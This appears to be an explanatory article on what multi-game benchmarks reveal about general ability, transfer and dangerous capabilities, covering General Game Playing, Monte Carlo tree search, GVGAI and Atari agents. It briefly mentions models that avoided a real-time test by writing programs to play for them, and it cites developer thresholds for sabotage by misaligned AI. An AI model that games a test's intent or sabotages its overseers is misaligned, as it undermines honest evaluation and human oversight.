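# What multi-game benchmarks show about general ability, transfer and dangerous capabilities in AI

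## What a multi-game benchmark measures and which abilities are called dangerous

A multi-game benchmark is a set of games on which researchers score a single AI method or system under common rules. The games may be fixed in advance or generated by a program, and they range from board games and Atari games to 3D worlds and small puzzles without instructions. The General Game Playing competition, an early example, began in 2005, and ARC-AGI-3 and GlyphBench date from 2026.

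Single games had turned out to be poor evidence of general ability. In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess drew on all of rational human thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, researchers had learned a good deal about building chess programs but little about anything else. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains that people need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, but a machine can win without any of them. A varied set of games should make such shortcuts harder to find.

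It is an open question how well success at fifty games predicts whether a system can play a fifty-first, write working programs or break into a well-defended computer network. Each of these tasks is further from what the test measured. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the case for a generous answer in *AI GAMESTORE*. They argue that people design games as miniatures of real activities, so the space of all games that humans could invent and enjoy covers nearly every human skill. But this argument applies to all conceivable human games, and a benchmark contains only a few dozen.

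### Agents, rewards and harnesses

Most game experiments use a set-up from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent is whatever chooses the actions. The game sends the agent an observation, such as a screen image, and a reward, such as points. The agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which in modern systems is usually a neural network.

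Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. An agent that keeps count of the results can do better if the coins are biased, because it changes its policy in response.

A language-model agent is built around a model trained mainly on text, and often on images too. The model cannot press buttons itself, so software called a harness shows it the game, stores its memory and passes on its actions. In the harness that Ying and colleagues built, the game pauses every second. The model receives a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, the list of available actions and its own scratchpad of notes. It returns an updated scratchpad and five lists of actions, one for each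 fifth of the next second. Two minutes of play take 120 such exchanges.

A score on a game benchmark describes the model and its harness together, and the harness can decide the result. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 75.0% of 100 generated minigames when the game waited for its answer, but 9.0% of the same minigames when the game kept running. When the testers let leading models write code, the models avoided the time pressure by writing programs to play in their place.

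### The steps of transfer

Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on how well a system performs others or how quickly it learns them. It is negative when earlier training leaves the system worse off than if it had started fresh. Reports of "general" game playing cover at least six different achievements, and only some of them involve transfer.

| Step | What the system faces in the test | Example |
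|---|---|---|
| Same method, retrained for each game | A game on which its own separate network has trained | DreamerV3, an RL method: one configuration for more than 150 tasks, with a new policy learned for each |
| One network on its training games | The games it trained on, all played with one set of weights | Multi-Game Decision Transformer on 41 Atari games |
| New levels | Familiar rules, unfamiliar layouts | Procgen: 16 game-like environments with program-generated levels |
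| Altered versions of a game | A familiar title with other rules, rewards or opponents | Atari games switched to a different mode |
| New games | A title kept out of training | SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent, in *Goat Simulator 3* |
| Tasks outside games | Other work, such as programming | The GlyphBench experiments of 2026 |

The first row covers algorithm reuse. DreamerV3 is trained from scratch on each game, so fifty good scores show that the algorithm is robust. They are grounds for predicting that it would work on a fifty-first game after fresh training, but not for predicting how an already trained network would play that game. A single network that scores well on all fifty of its training games is more impressive as engineering, but it may have learned fifty separate skills. The benchmark tests a network on unseen material only when it includes new levels.

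The rows do not run strictly from easy to hard. Luo and colleagues point out that a new mode can change a game's rules drastically, while two different titles may share their controls and aims. An agent may also need only part of the skill to succeed in a new game. It might recognise the objects on the screen and handle the controls, having learned both elsewhere, and never have to work out an unfamiliar rule.

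It is hard to keep a game entirely out of training. SIMA's designers held several games out of its training in how to act, but they had already tuned its image-processing networks on pictures from some of those games, though not from *Goat Simulator 3*. The problem is larger for language models, whose training text may include walkthroughs and even a game's code. SpireBench, a test based on the card game *Slay the Spire*, checked for this by consistently renaming every term in the game, and found that part of the models' performance depended on what they already knew about it. A careful report therefore also states whether the test was zero-shot, with no further training on the new task, or came after practice on it.

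### Two formal accounts of general ability

Legg and Hutter started from definitions that psychologists had given and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then took the widest range they could define, every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, on the condition that the total reward in each never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum over all of them:

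$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of all environments. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a game whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because an agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, and they want the measure to favour agents that follow Occam's razor and try the simplest explanation first.

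Deep Blue scores low on this scale. Its value for chess is very high, but chess is one term with a small weight, and its value elsewhere is close to zero. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

The sum is not computable because $K$ is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build, and any real test can use only a finite sample of environments. A multi-game benchmark is at best such a sample, and its games were usually chosen because they were popular or convenient.

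The weights are also open to dispute. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but reject Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Ying and colleagues object that universal weightings of this type put most of the weight on games that no human would ever build or enjoy. They would instead weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on.

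Chollet's objection goes deeper, because he does not think that performance is the right thing to add up. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains, over a stated scope of tasks, from what it started with and what it experienced. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

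$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that ends in success, and $p_C$ is its probability. $P_T$ is priors, the share of the solution already built into the system. $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the relevant new information that the system takes in during training. $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution supplied by neither the starting system nor the simplest program that was perfect in training. If two systems solve the same task with equal generalisation difficulty, and one needed four times as much prior knowledge and experience, it gets a quarter of the credit. The terms again depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so this too is a definition that no one could run as a test as it stands.

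Chollet includes the denominator because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more training. He describes a program that only looks up the most similar situation in its memory and repeats the action stored there. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game without being able to do much else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the battle game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

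If developers know a benchmark's fifty games beforehand, they can train for all fifty, and in Chollet's view a benchmark with more games still measures skills rather than the ability to acquire them. He asks for tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. New levels of a known game do not meet that standard, because the developers know the rules and can often generate as many practice levels as they like. His ARC puzzles, and later the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, are attempts to meet it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

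### How the choice of games changes the ranking

A made-up example with two agents and three games shows how much depends on the weights. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| | Maze | Platform game | Bluffing game | Equal weights | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | **0.50** | **0.59** |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.60** | **0.45** |

B wins with equal weights, but A wins with the weights in the last column, which are those Legg and Hutter's rule would assign if the shortest descriptions of the three games were one, two and three bits long (real ones are far longer). The choice of games can also change the winner. Without the bluffing game, A leads by 0.70 to 0.50 on equal weights. Adding a second maze, nearly identical to the first, puts A ahead by 0.60 to 0.55, although neither agent has learned anything. If B had practised all three games for a year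 and A was new to them, Chollet's measure could favour A even with the same scores.

Benchmark designers often weight each game equally and rescale the scores, for instance to a human-normalised score on which random play is 0% and a chosen human reference is 100%. Rescaling makes points in different games comparable, but designers still have to decide which games to include and whether ten similar shooting games should count ten times.

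### Open-endedness

A benchmark of fifty games has a fixed list of tasks, but much of what people do does not. Researchers call a task or an environment open-ended when it has no fixed set of goals and new problems and solutions keep appearing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to systems and defines it formally. In this definition, an observer watches a system produce a series of outputs, such as designs, strategies or proofs, and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a later item that is still harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the past always makes a given future item easier to predict.

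A television showing static fails the definition because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, the static offers nothing new. A television that jumps between unrelated channels also fails because, although it keeps surprising the observer, the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

By this standard, a system can be both open-ended and narrow. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. During training it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from, but only in Go. AdA, an agent trained on XLand's successor, which has 25 billion possible task variants, was far broader. Yet its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limits of the task space and of the agent's network.

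### Which capabilities developers call dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. The working lists come largely from AI developers, who use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets thresholds in these areas:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model gives significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining such weapons and using them.
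- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier.
- **Sabotage by misaligned AI.** The system has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

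OpenAI's list overlaps with this one. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

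A game score compares a system with other players of the same game, while Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on what people could do only with the model. A model that is mediocre by expert standards can still give a novice dangerous help.

The hypothesis being tested is that systems that do well across many games are more likely to have dangerous capabilities, so game scores could serve as a warning. A correlation between the two would support this, but only weakly if larger and better-trained models do better at everything. A stronger claim would be that training on games itself produces the dangerous capabilities.

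The hypothesis fails if a system scores high on games but poses no such danger. A program that masters many board games through search and self-play may be unable to read a line of computer code, so its high scores would raise a false alarm. The hypothesis also fails if a dangerous system plays badly, and this error is worse for safety because there would be no warning. Astra, the model that passed only 9.0% of the minigames in real time, is also the first that OpenAI has placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

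## General Game Playing: programs that receive the rules at the start of a match

Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could not play draughts. Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University also saw a problem in how much of the interesting analysis Deep Blue's programmers had done before the first move, which was most of it. In 2005 they launched the General Game Playing competition, with a $10,000 prize for the winner, to have programs do that analysis themselves. Entrants built a program without knowing which games it would play. The program received the rules just before each match, and no person could help it after that.

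The idea predates the competition. Jacques Pitrat described a program for chess-like games in 1968, and Barney Pell, who helped set up the 2005 competition, built one in the 1990s that played newly generated variants of chess. The competition added a common language for rules and a referee. A server sent each program the rules, its role and two time limits, such as 90 seconds to prepare and 30 seconds per move. If a program answered too late, the server picked a legal move for it. The games included solo puzzles, two-player contests, and games with both allies and opponents.

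### The Game Description Language

The organisers wrote the rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), a form of logic programming. A GDL description treats a position as a list of facts, such as "the cell in row 1, column 1 contains an x". A few reserved words do most of the work:

| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| init | a fact that holds at the start of the game |
| true | a fact that holds now |
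| legal | a move that a player may make now |
| does | the move that a player is making |
| next | a fact that will hold after the current moves |
| goal | a player's score, from 0 to 100 |
| terminal | the game is over |

One rule of tic-tac-toe looks like this:

```
(<= (next (cell ?row ?col x))
    (does xplayer (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (cell ?row ?col blank)))
```

The arrow means "if", and a question mark introduces a variable. The rule means that the cell in a given row and column will contain an x if the x player marks that cell and it is blank now.

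In GDL, any fact that does not follow from the rules is false, and each new position starts with no facts carried over from the last one. Tic-tac-toe therefore needs an extra rule to keep old marks in place, because otherwise every x and o would disappear one move after a player drew it.

Björnsson and Finnsson explain in *CADIAPLAYER* (2009) that competition organisers scrambled every word in the rules except the reserved ones, so a program could not look for the word "king" and load a chess strategy. The original Game Description Language (GDL) covers only finite games without dice or hidden cards. A later extension, GDL-II, added both.

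A program can use a GDL description to compute every legal move, the exact result of any sequence of moves and the final scores, without making a move in the real game. The description therefore works as a perfect simulator, and the method that came to dominate the competition depends on it.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

The 2005 and 2006 winners, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, looked several moves ahead and then estimated how good each resulting position was. Chess programs do the same, but their programmers know what a good chess position looks like. A general player has to work out a scoring formula from the rules in the time available, and a bad formula can make it pursue the wrong objective.

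CadiaPlayer, which Björnsson and Finnsson built at Reykjavík University, did without such a formula. It played large numbers of imaginary games to the end and counted the results. According to Finnsson and Björnsson, it was the first general game player to use this method, Monte Carlo tree search, which then became mainstream. The program keeps a tree of positions in memory and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

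1. From the current position, it chooses moves by a formula for as long as it stays inside the tree. It tries every untested move once before it repeats any.
2. Once outside the tree, it plays random moves for all players until the game ends.
3. It adds the first new position it met to the tree.
4. It passes the final score back along the path and updates each move's average score and number of visits.

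The formula is called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", and comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They took the idea from the problem of a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always returns to the machine with the best average may abandon a better one after an unlucky start, while one who plays all the machines equally wastes money on the bad ones. UCT adds a bonus to the average of each move, and the bonus is larger for moves that the program has tried less often:

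$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \left\{ Q(s,a) + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right\}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score after move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ in $s$. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus. Björnsson and Finnsson used 40, with game scores ranging from 0 to 100.

Suppose that CadiaPlayer has simulated 100 games from a position with three possible moves, scoring 100 for a win and 0 for a loss:

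| Move | Simulations | Wins | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 39 | 65 | 11.1 | 76.1 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 50 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50 | 27.1 | **77.1** |

The next simulation starts with move C. Its average is no better than B's, but it rests on only ten games. If that simulation ends in a loss, C's total drops to 71.4 and the program goes back to A. If it ends in a win, C's total rises to 80.5 and the program tries it again. When time runs out, the bonus no longer counts, and CadiaPlayer plays the move with the highest average, which is A in the table.

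Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, in decision problems of limited length, the chance of settling on a wrong move shrinks towards zero as the number of simulations grows. The proof assumes that the program can sample the results of its actions from a model. GDL provided such a model for CadiaPlayer.

The approach worked well. The 2007 preliminaries included more than 40 different games, and in the second half CadiaPlayer took over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all took well under 70%. It won the title that year, and CADIA, the group behind it, reports three world championships in all. In Björnsson and Finnsson's own tests on eight two-player games, the UCT version scored between 77% and 93% against a version that chose all its simulated moves at random. When given twice as much thinking time as an identical copy, the program also won 63% to 78% of the time, depending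 on the game.

Random play also misjudges some moves. In Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawns, a player can make a reckless advance that has exactly one good reply. Most random replies miss it, so the advance looks excellent. Björnsson and Finnsson partly fixed this by having the program record how well each move did across all positions and favour the successful ones in its simulations. The new version won 89% of its Breakthrough games against the old one, but the change made no difference in Connect Four. Some chess-like games remained difficult because random players can move pieces aimlessly for a very long time. UCT was also close to useless on large solo puzzles.

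### What CadiaPlayer carried from game to game

CadiaPlayer learned during a match, since its averages improved with every simulation. None of this learning helped it in the next game, because each game started a new process that built a new tree.

The competition's organisers had expected that a program able to apply lessons from one game to another would have an advantage. The University of Texas entered a program that compared the structure of games to find similar ones, then used what it had learned in one to get a head start in another. It finished near the top in the first few competitions but never won.

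CadiaPlayer's breadth thus came from reusing one algorithm. The search was general, and the rules supplied all the knowledge specific to each game. The reuse is still striking because CadiaPlayer, unlike DreamerV3, could start on a new game within seconds. A natural next question is how well a general player would do without the simulator.

### Video games with and without a simulator

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began in 2014. Its founders had seen entrants to a car-racing contest get faster by adding more and more engineering for that one game. As Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues recount in *General Video Game AI* (2018), the founders concluded that the best way to prevent this was to test programs on games their developers had never seen. The games were small two-dimensional arcade games, and the programs never received the written rules.

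In the planning tracks, however, the organisers supplied a simulator, known as a forward model. The program had 40 milliseconds per move, during which it could copy the current game state, try an action in the copy and see the result. OLETS, a tree-search program, won the first contest. YOLOBOT, which switched between several methods depending on the game, later won four contests.

The learning track, added in 2017, had no forward model. Programs practised on some levels of a game and then played others. The 2018 edition used three games and attracted two entries, both from the same group. On the first game's three test levels, the better entry scored −2, 1 and −1, about the same as random play. OLETS, which the organisers ran with a forward model for comparison, scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1. One of the organisers' sample programs, which used a standard deep-learning method, beat OLETS on the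 first of these levels with 61.5 points, but that level closely resembled a practice level. On the other two, the program scored −1 and 0.3.

Results did not improve in later years. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a program that pressed buttons at random came first on points at one of the two 2019 events, although one entry won more games. In 2020 only one of five entries beat the random program, winning 10 of its 180 attempts, and in 2021 nobody entered.

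Hu and colleagues then compared planners and learners on the same games. Their own learner saw the whole screen together with a close-up of its surroundings, and it trained for a million steps on two levels of each game. The results below are for two maze-like games that give points only rarely:

| Wins on three new levels | *WaterPuzzle* | *TrappedHero* |
|---|---|---|
| OLETS, with simulator | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
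| Basic Monte Carlo tree search, with simulator | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Hu and colleagues' learner, no simulator | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Random play | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

On the practice levels, the learner won 25 of 40 attempts at *WaterPuzzle* and 20 of 40 at *TrappedHero*. In *WaterPuzzle*, the player must fetch a key and carry it to a door, which people find extremely easy. Hu and colleagues suspect that their learners memorised the route through particular mazes.

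The fall was smaller where points came often. In *GoldDigger*, a game of collecting jewels, the same learner reached 58% to 67% of OLETS's average score on the new levels, far above random play. The table also shows that having a simulator does not guarantee success, since basic tree search rarely found the key and the door within 40 milliseconds.

Comparing the planning and learning tracks does not isolate the value of a simulator. A planner works out its moves afresh on every level, so a new layout hardly affects it, while a learner has to generalise from the two layouts it has practised on. The learning track also drew few entries, some of which failed only because the screen had changed size. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, but good evidence that success in the planning track did not depend on learning how a game works.

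### Language models as simulators

A language model can read a set of rules without special software, so it might be able to replace the simulator. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk tested this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026). They collected 86 GDL descriptions from public archives and chose 35 that varied in structure. They gave four models four tasks: work out the next position, list all legal moves, work out the position after five given moves, and produce five legal moves of their own and the resulting position. An ordinary GDL program supplied the correct answers. An answer counted as exact only if every fact was right and none was missing.

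| Exact answers, average over 35 games | Next position | Legal moves | Position after five moves | Own five moves and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

These error rates are for models from 2025 or slightly earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger.

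Even so, 95.6% per move is a modest success rate for a simulator, because tree search has to simulate whole games many times. If errors were independent, that rate would give a correct position after five moves about 80% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than that. Listing legal moves was harder than applying a given one, because the model had to find every possibility. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the next position exactly right 85% of the time but the full list of legal moves only 15% of the time.

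Some of the mistakes came from applying common sense. In a trading game called *farmers*, the written rules omitted that a player who buys one commodity loses any other commodity held before. The two Gemini models applied the missing rule anyway. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. Other errors, such as misplaced brackets, had less to do with reasoning.

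Świechowski and colleagues also disguised the names in the rules and repeated the five-move task. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.4% to 64.3% when random strings replaced the names, to 58.3% with numbered placeholders such as "term1", and to 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. Misleading words evidently did more harm than meaningless ones. They call the overall decline mild, which is fair for the strongest model but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which dropped from 38.9% to below 9% under every disguise. CadiaPlayer played with scrambled names in every competition, and this did not affect its play because it never used the names' meanings.

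A language model can also write the simulator as a computer program and leave the playing to tree search. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a plain-language description of a game and records of a few random matches. The model wrote the rules as Python code, and the system tested the code against the records and sent any errors back for correction. Tree search with the finished code matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, four of which Lehrach and colleagues had invented for the test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a score of 29 to 1 for the same kind of system in Connect Four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that search can begin at once if the code has the rules right. Tests against recorded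 matches can catch only the mistakes that show up in those matches.

These hybrids return to the old method of general search over an explicit simulator, but a machine can now turn an informal description of a game into the formal one that people at Stanford used to write by hand.

### What the competition showed

The competition ran until 2016. It showed that one search method, given correct rules and some seconds per move, could play dozens of games for which nobody had prepared it. It is less clear how well the method played in absolute terms, because the programs competed with one another. A program that took 85% of the points against other general players could still lose to a specialised program or a strong human. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit the event with renewing interest in more general approaches to game playing,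 and the spread of Monte Carlo tree search among the entrants supports this.

The founders also had a larger aim, in the tradition of the "advice taker", a machine that the AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed in 1958 and that people would program just by describing a situation and a goal. This aim was useful as a research programme because it gave developers a reason to abandon tricks that worked only in chess. Calling the results a step towards general intelligence added little to what the scores showed. A GDL description tells the player which objects exist, what every action does and what counts as success. Outside games, an agent usually has to discover much of this for itself, as it does in games that hide their rules, such as those of ARC-AGI-3.

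For the same reason, these scores don't measure dangerous capabilities. Before CadiaPlayer could attack a computer network, someone would have to describe the network as a finite game, with every possible action and its exact consequences. Much of a hacker's work is discovering those actions and consequences.

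## Atari: one learning method trained separately on each game

CadiaPlayer received the rules of each game, and the GVGAI planners received a simulator. The best-known Atari agents received neither. They had only the screen, the buttons and the points they scored, and had to learn everything else by playing.

These experiments use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which connects a program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012, journal version 2013), Marc Bellemare and colleagues presented it as a way to evaluate "general, domain-independent agents". The console has hundreds of games, and most studies use 49 to 61 of them. The games vary widely, and people find them challenging. Outside companies designed them, so AI researchers could not tailor the games to their own methods.

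People soon treated good scores across this collection as a sign of progress towards general AI. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls an algorithm "generally competent" if it can play the whole range of Atari games, and links the platform to the goal of artificial general intelligence. Readers can easily mistake this claim about an algorithm for one about a trained agent.

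### How DQN learned a game

The deep Q-network, or DQN, made the platform famous in 2015. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it around a neural network that takes in recent screen images and estimates, for each possible action, how many more points the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Each step into the future multiplies the value of points by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, so later points count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one in case it leads to something better.

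Training compares each estimate with what happened next:

$$\text{error} = R + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{q}(s', a') - q(s, a)$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate for the action $a$ that the agent took on screen $s$, $R$ is the reward it then received, and $s'$ is the next screen. The term $\tilde{q}$ comes from a second copy of the network that changes less often, which keeps training stable. Suppose the network estimated 10 points for moving left. The agent moves left and gains 1 point, and the highest estimate for the next screen is 11. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate should have been $1 + 0.99 \times 11 = 11.89$. The error is 1.89, so training adjusts the network to raise its estimate slightly.

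DQN also stored its past experience and trained on random samples from it. Performance fell severely without this step, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015). To help the same settings work on every game, DQN replaced every reward with −1, 0 or 1, so it did not matter whether a game awarded points in ones or in thousands (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*).

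DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. It scored over 75% as high as a professional games tester on more than half of the games. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and let the ball destroy the bricks from behind. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent" and imagined similar technology planning a backpacking trip through Europe.

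DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games but trained a new network on each one. Training runs later came to use 200 million frames per game as the usual length, or about 38 days of continuous play. A run takes about a week on one graphics processor, so a full set of 61 games takes more than a year of processor time. Other researchers have trained one network on several Atari games or tested transfer between a game's official variants, but the results that made DQN and Agent57 well known came from training a separate network for each game.

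### The human-normalised score

A point in *Pong* is worth far more than a point in *Asterix*, so researchers rescale the scores before they combine them. The human-normalised score is:

$$\text{HNS} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

In *Skiing*, where scores are negative, random play gets −17,098 and the human reference is −4,337. An agent halfway between them, at about −10,718, scores 50%. The best possible result, −3,272, scores only 108%. In *Beam Rider*, a DeepMind agent called MuZero scored 27,469%, which adds over 250 times as much to an average across games as a perfect result in *Skiing*.

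This makes the mean a poor summary. Suppose that an agent scores 50% on 56 games and 10,000% on one. Its mean is $(56 \times 50 + 10{,}000) / 57$, or about 225%, more than twice the human reference, but its median is 50% and it falls short of the reference on every game but one.

The median can also hide failure on many games. An agent that scores 200% on 29 games and 0% on the other 28 has a median of 200%, although it has learned nothing in almost half of them. A capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100%, gives this agent 51%.

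### Agent57

By 2019 the best agents beat the human reference on more than 50 of 57 games, but often learned almost nothing on the rest. Some of the remaining games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, may require hundreds of actions before the first reward. In *Skiing*, the difficulty is instead working out which much earlier actions lowered the reward. The player gets it only at the end of the run, based on the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate.

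Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, dealt with both problems by letting the agent adjust its own goals. Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching situations unlike those it has met before:

$$r_j = r^{\text{game}} + \beta_j \, r^{\text{novelty}}$$

It learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight on novelty, $\beta_j$, and its own discount factor, $\gamma_j$. At the start of each attempt at the game, a controller picks one policy to follow. The controller uses a formula similar to the UCT formula CadiaPlayer used to choose moves, but counts only recent attempts.

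Agent57's discount factors ranged from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, a point 1,000 steps ahead keeps about 0.004% of its value, while at 0.9999 it keeps 90%. R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, also beat the human reference in *Skiing* when Badia and colleagues set its discount factor to 0.9999, but that setting made it very unstable on the full set of games. Agent57 could choose a long horizon for *Skiing* and a shorter one for *Hero* without a person changing its settings.

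It was the first deep RL agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. Whether it was the best agent overall depends on the summary:

| | MuZero | R2D2 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 51 | 52 | **57** |
| Mean | **5,662%** | 4,622% | 4,766% |
| Median | **2,382%** | 1,936% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 94.3% | **100%** |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 50% | **117%** |

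MuZero has the highest mean and median, but it did no better than random play in *Venture*. Badia and colleagues reasonably preferred the capped mean, since they wanted an agent that learned every game. They also reported the highest average Agent57 reached at any point in training. Machado and colleagues had advised against this because picking the best moment biases the result upwards and hides any later decline in performance.

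Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Later agents learned faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that the agent MEME scored about 862,000 in *Asterix* after 200 million frames, more than Agent57's 763,000 after 90 billion. In *Alien*, though, MEME scored only 41,000 after 200 million frames, compared with Agent57's 253,000 after 90 billion.

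### How good was the human reference?

On the usual Atari scale, 100% is the score of a professional games tester rather than a champion, although the word "superhuman" became common in Atari research. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the world records for 58 games on the same scale. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean was 99,300%. Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six improvements, had a median of about 200%.

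Toromanoff and colleagues then changed the scale so that the world record counted as 100%. Rainbow's median score dropped to 4.2%, and the agent beat the record in two games. A year later, Agent57 had a median score of 1,933% on the old scale, still less than half the median world record.

Differences in playing time explain little of this gap in a typical game. Researchers often stopped games after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, Rainbow's median score rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record under their stricter test rules. The limit matters more in easy games such as *Atlantis*, where a good agent never dies and its score mostly depends on how long the researchers let it play.

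A world record is a harsh standard that ordinary players come nowhere near. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested people after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. The participants averaged 460 points in *Kangaroo* and 997 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with the professional tester's reference scores of 3,035 and 6,952. The tester was much better than a beginner but much worse than a record holder. It was therefore fair to call an agent that matched the tester "human-level", but "superhuman" was an overstatement. Badia and colleagues were more careful, treating the reference as a sign of "reasonable performance" and noting that all agents were still far from optimal in some games.

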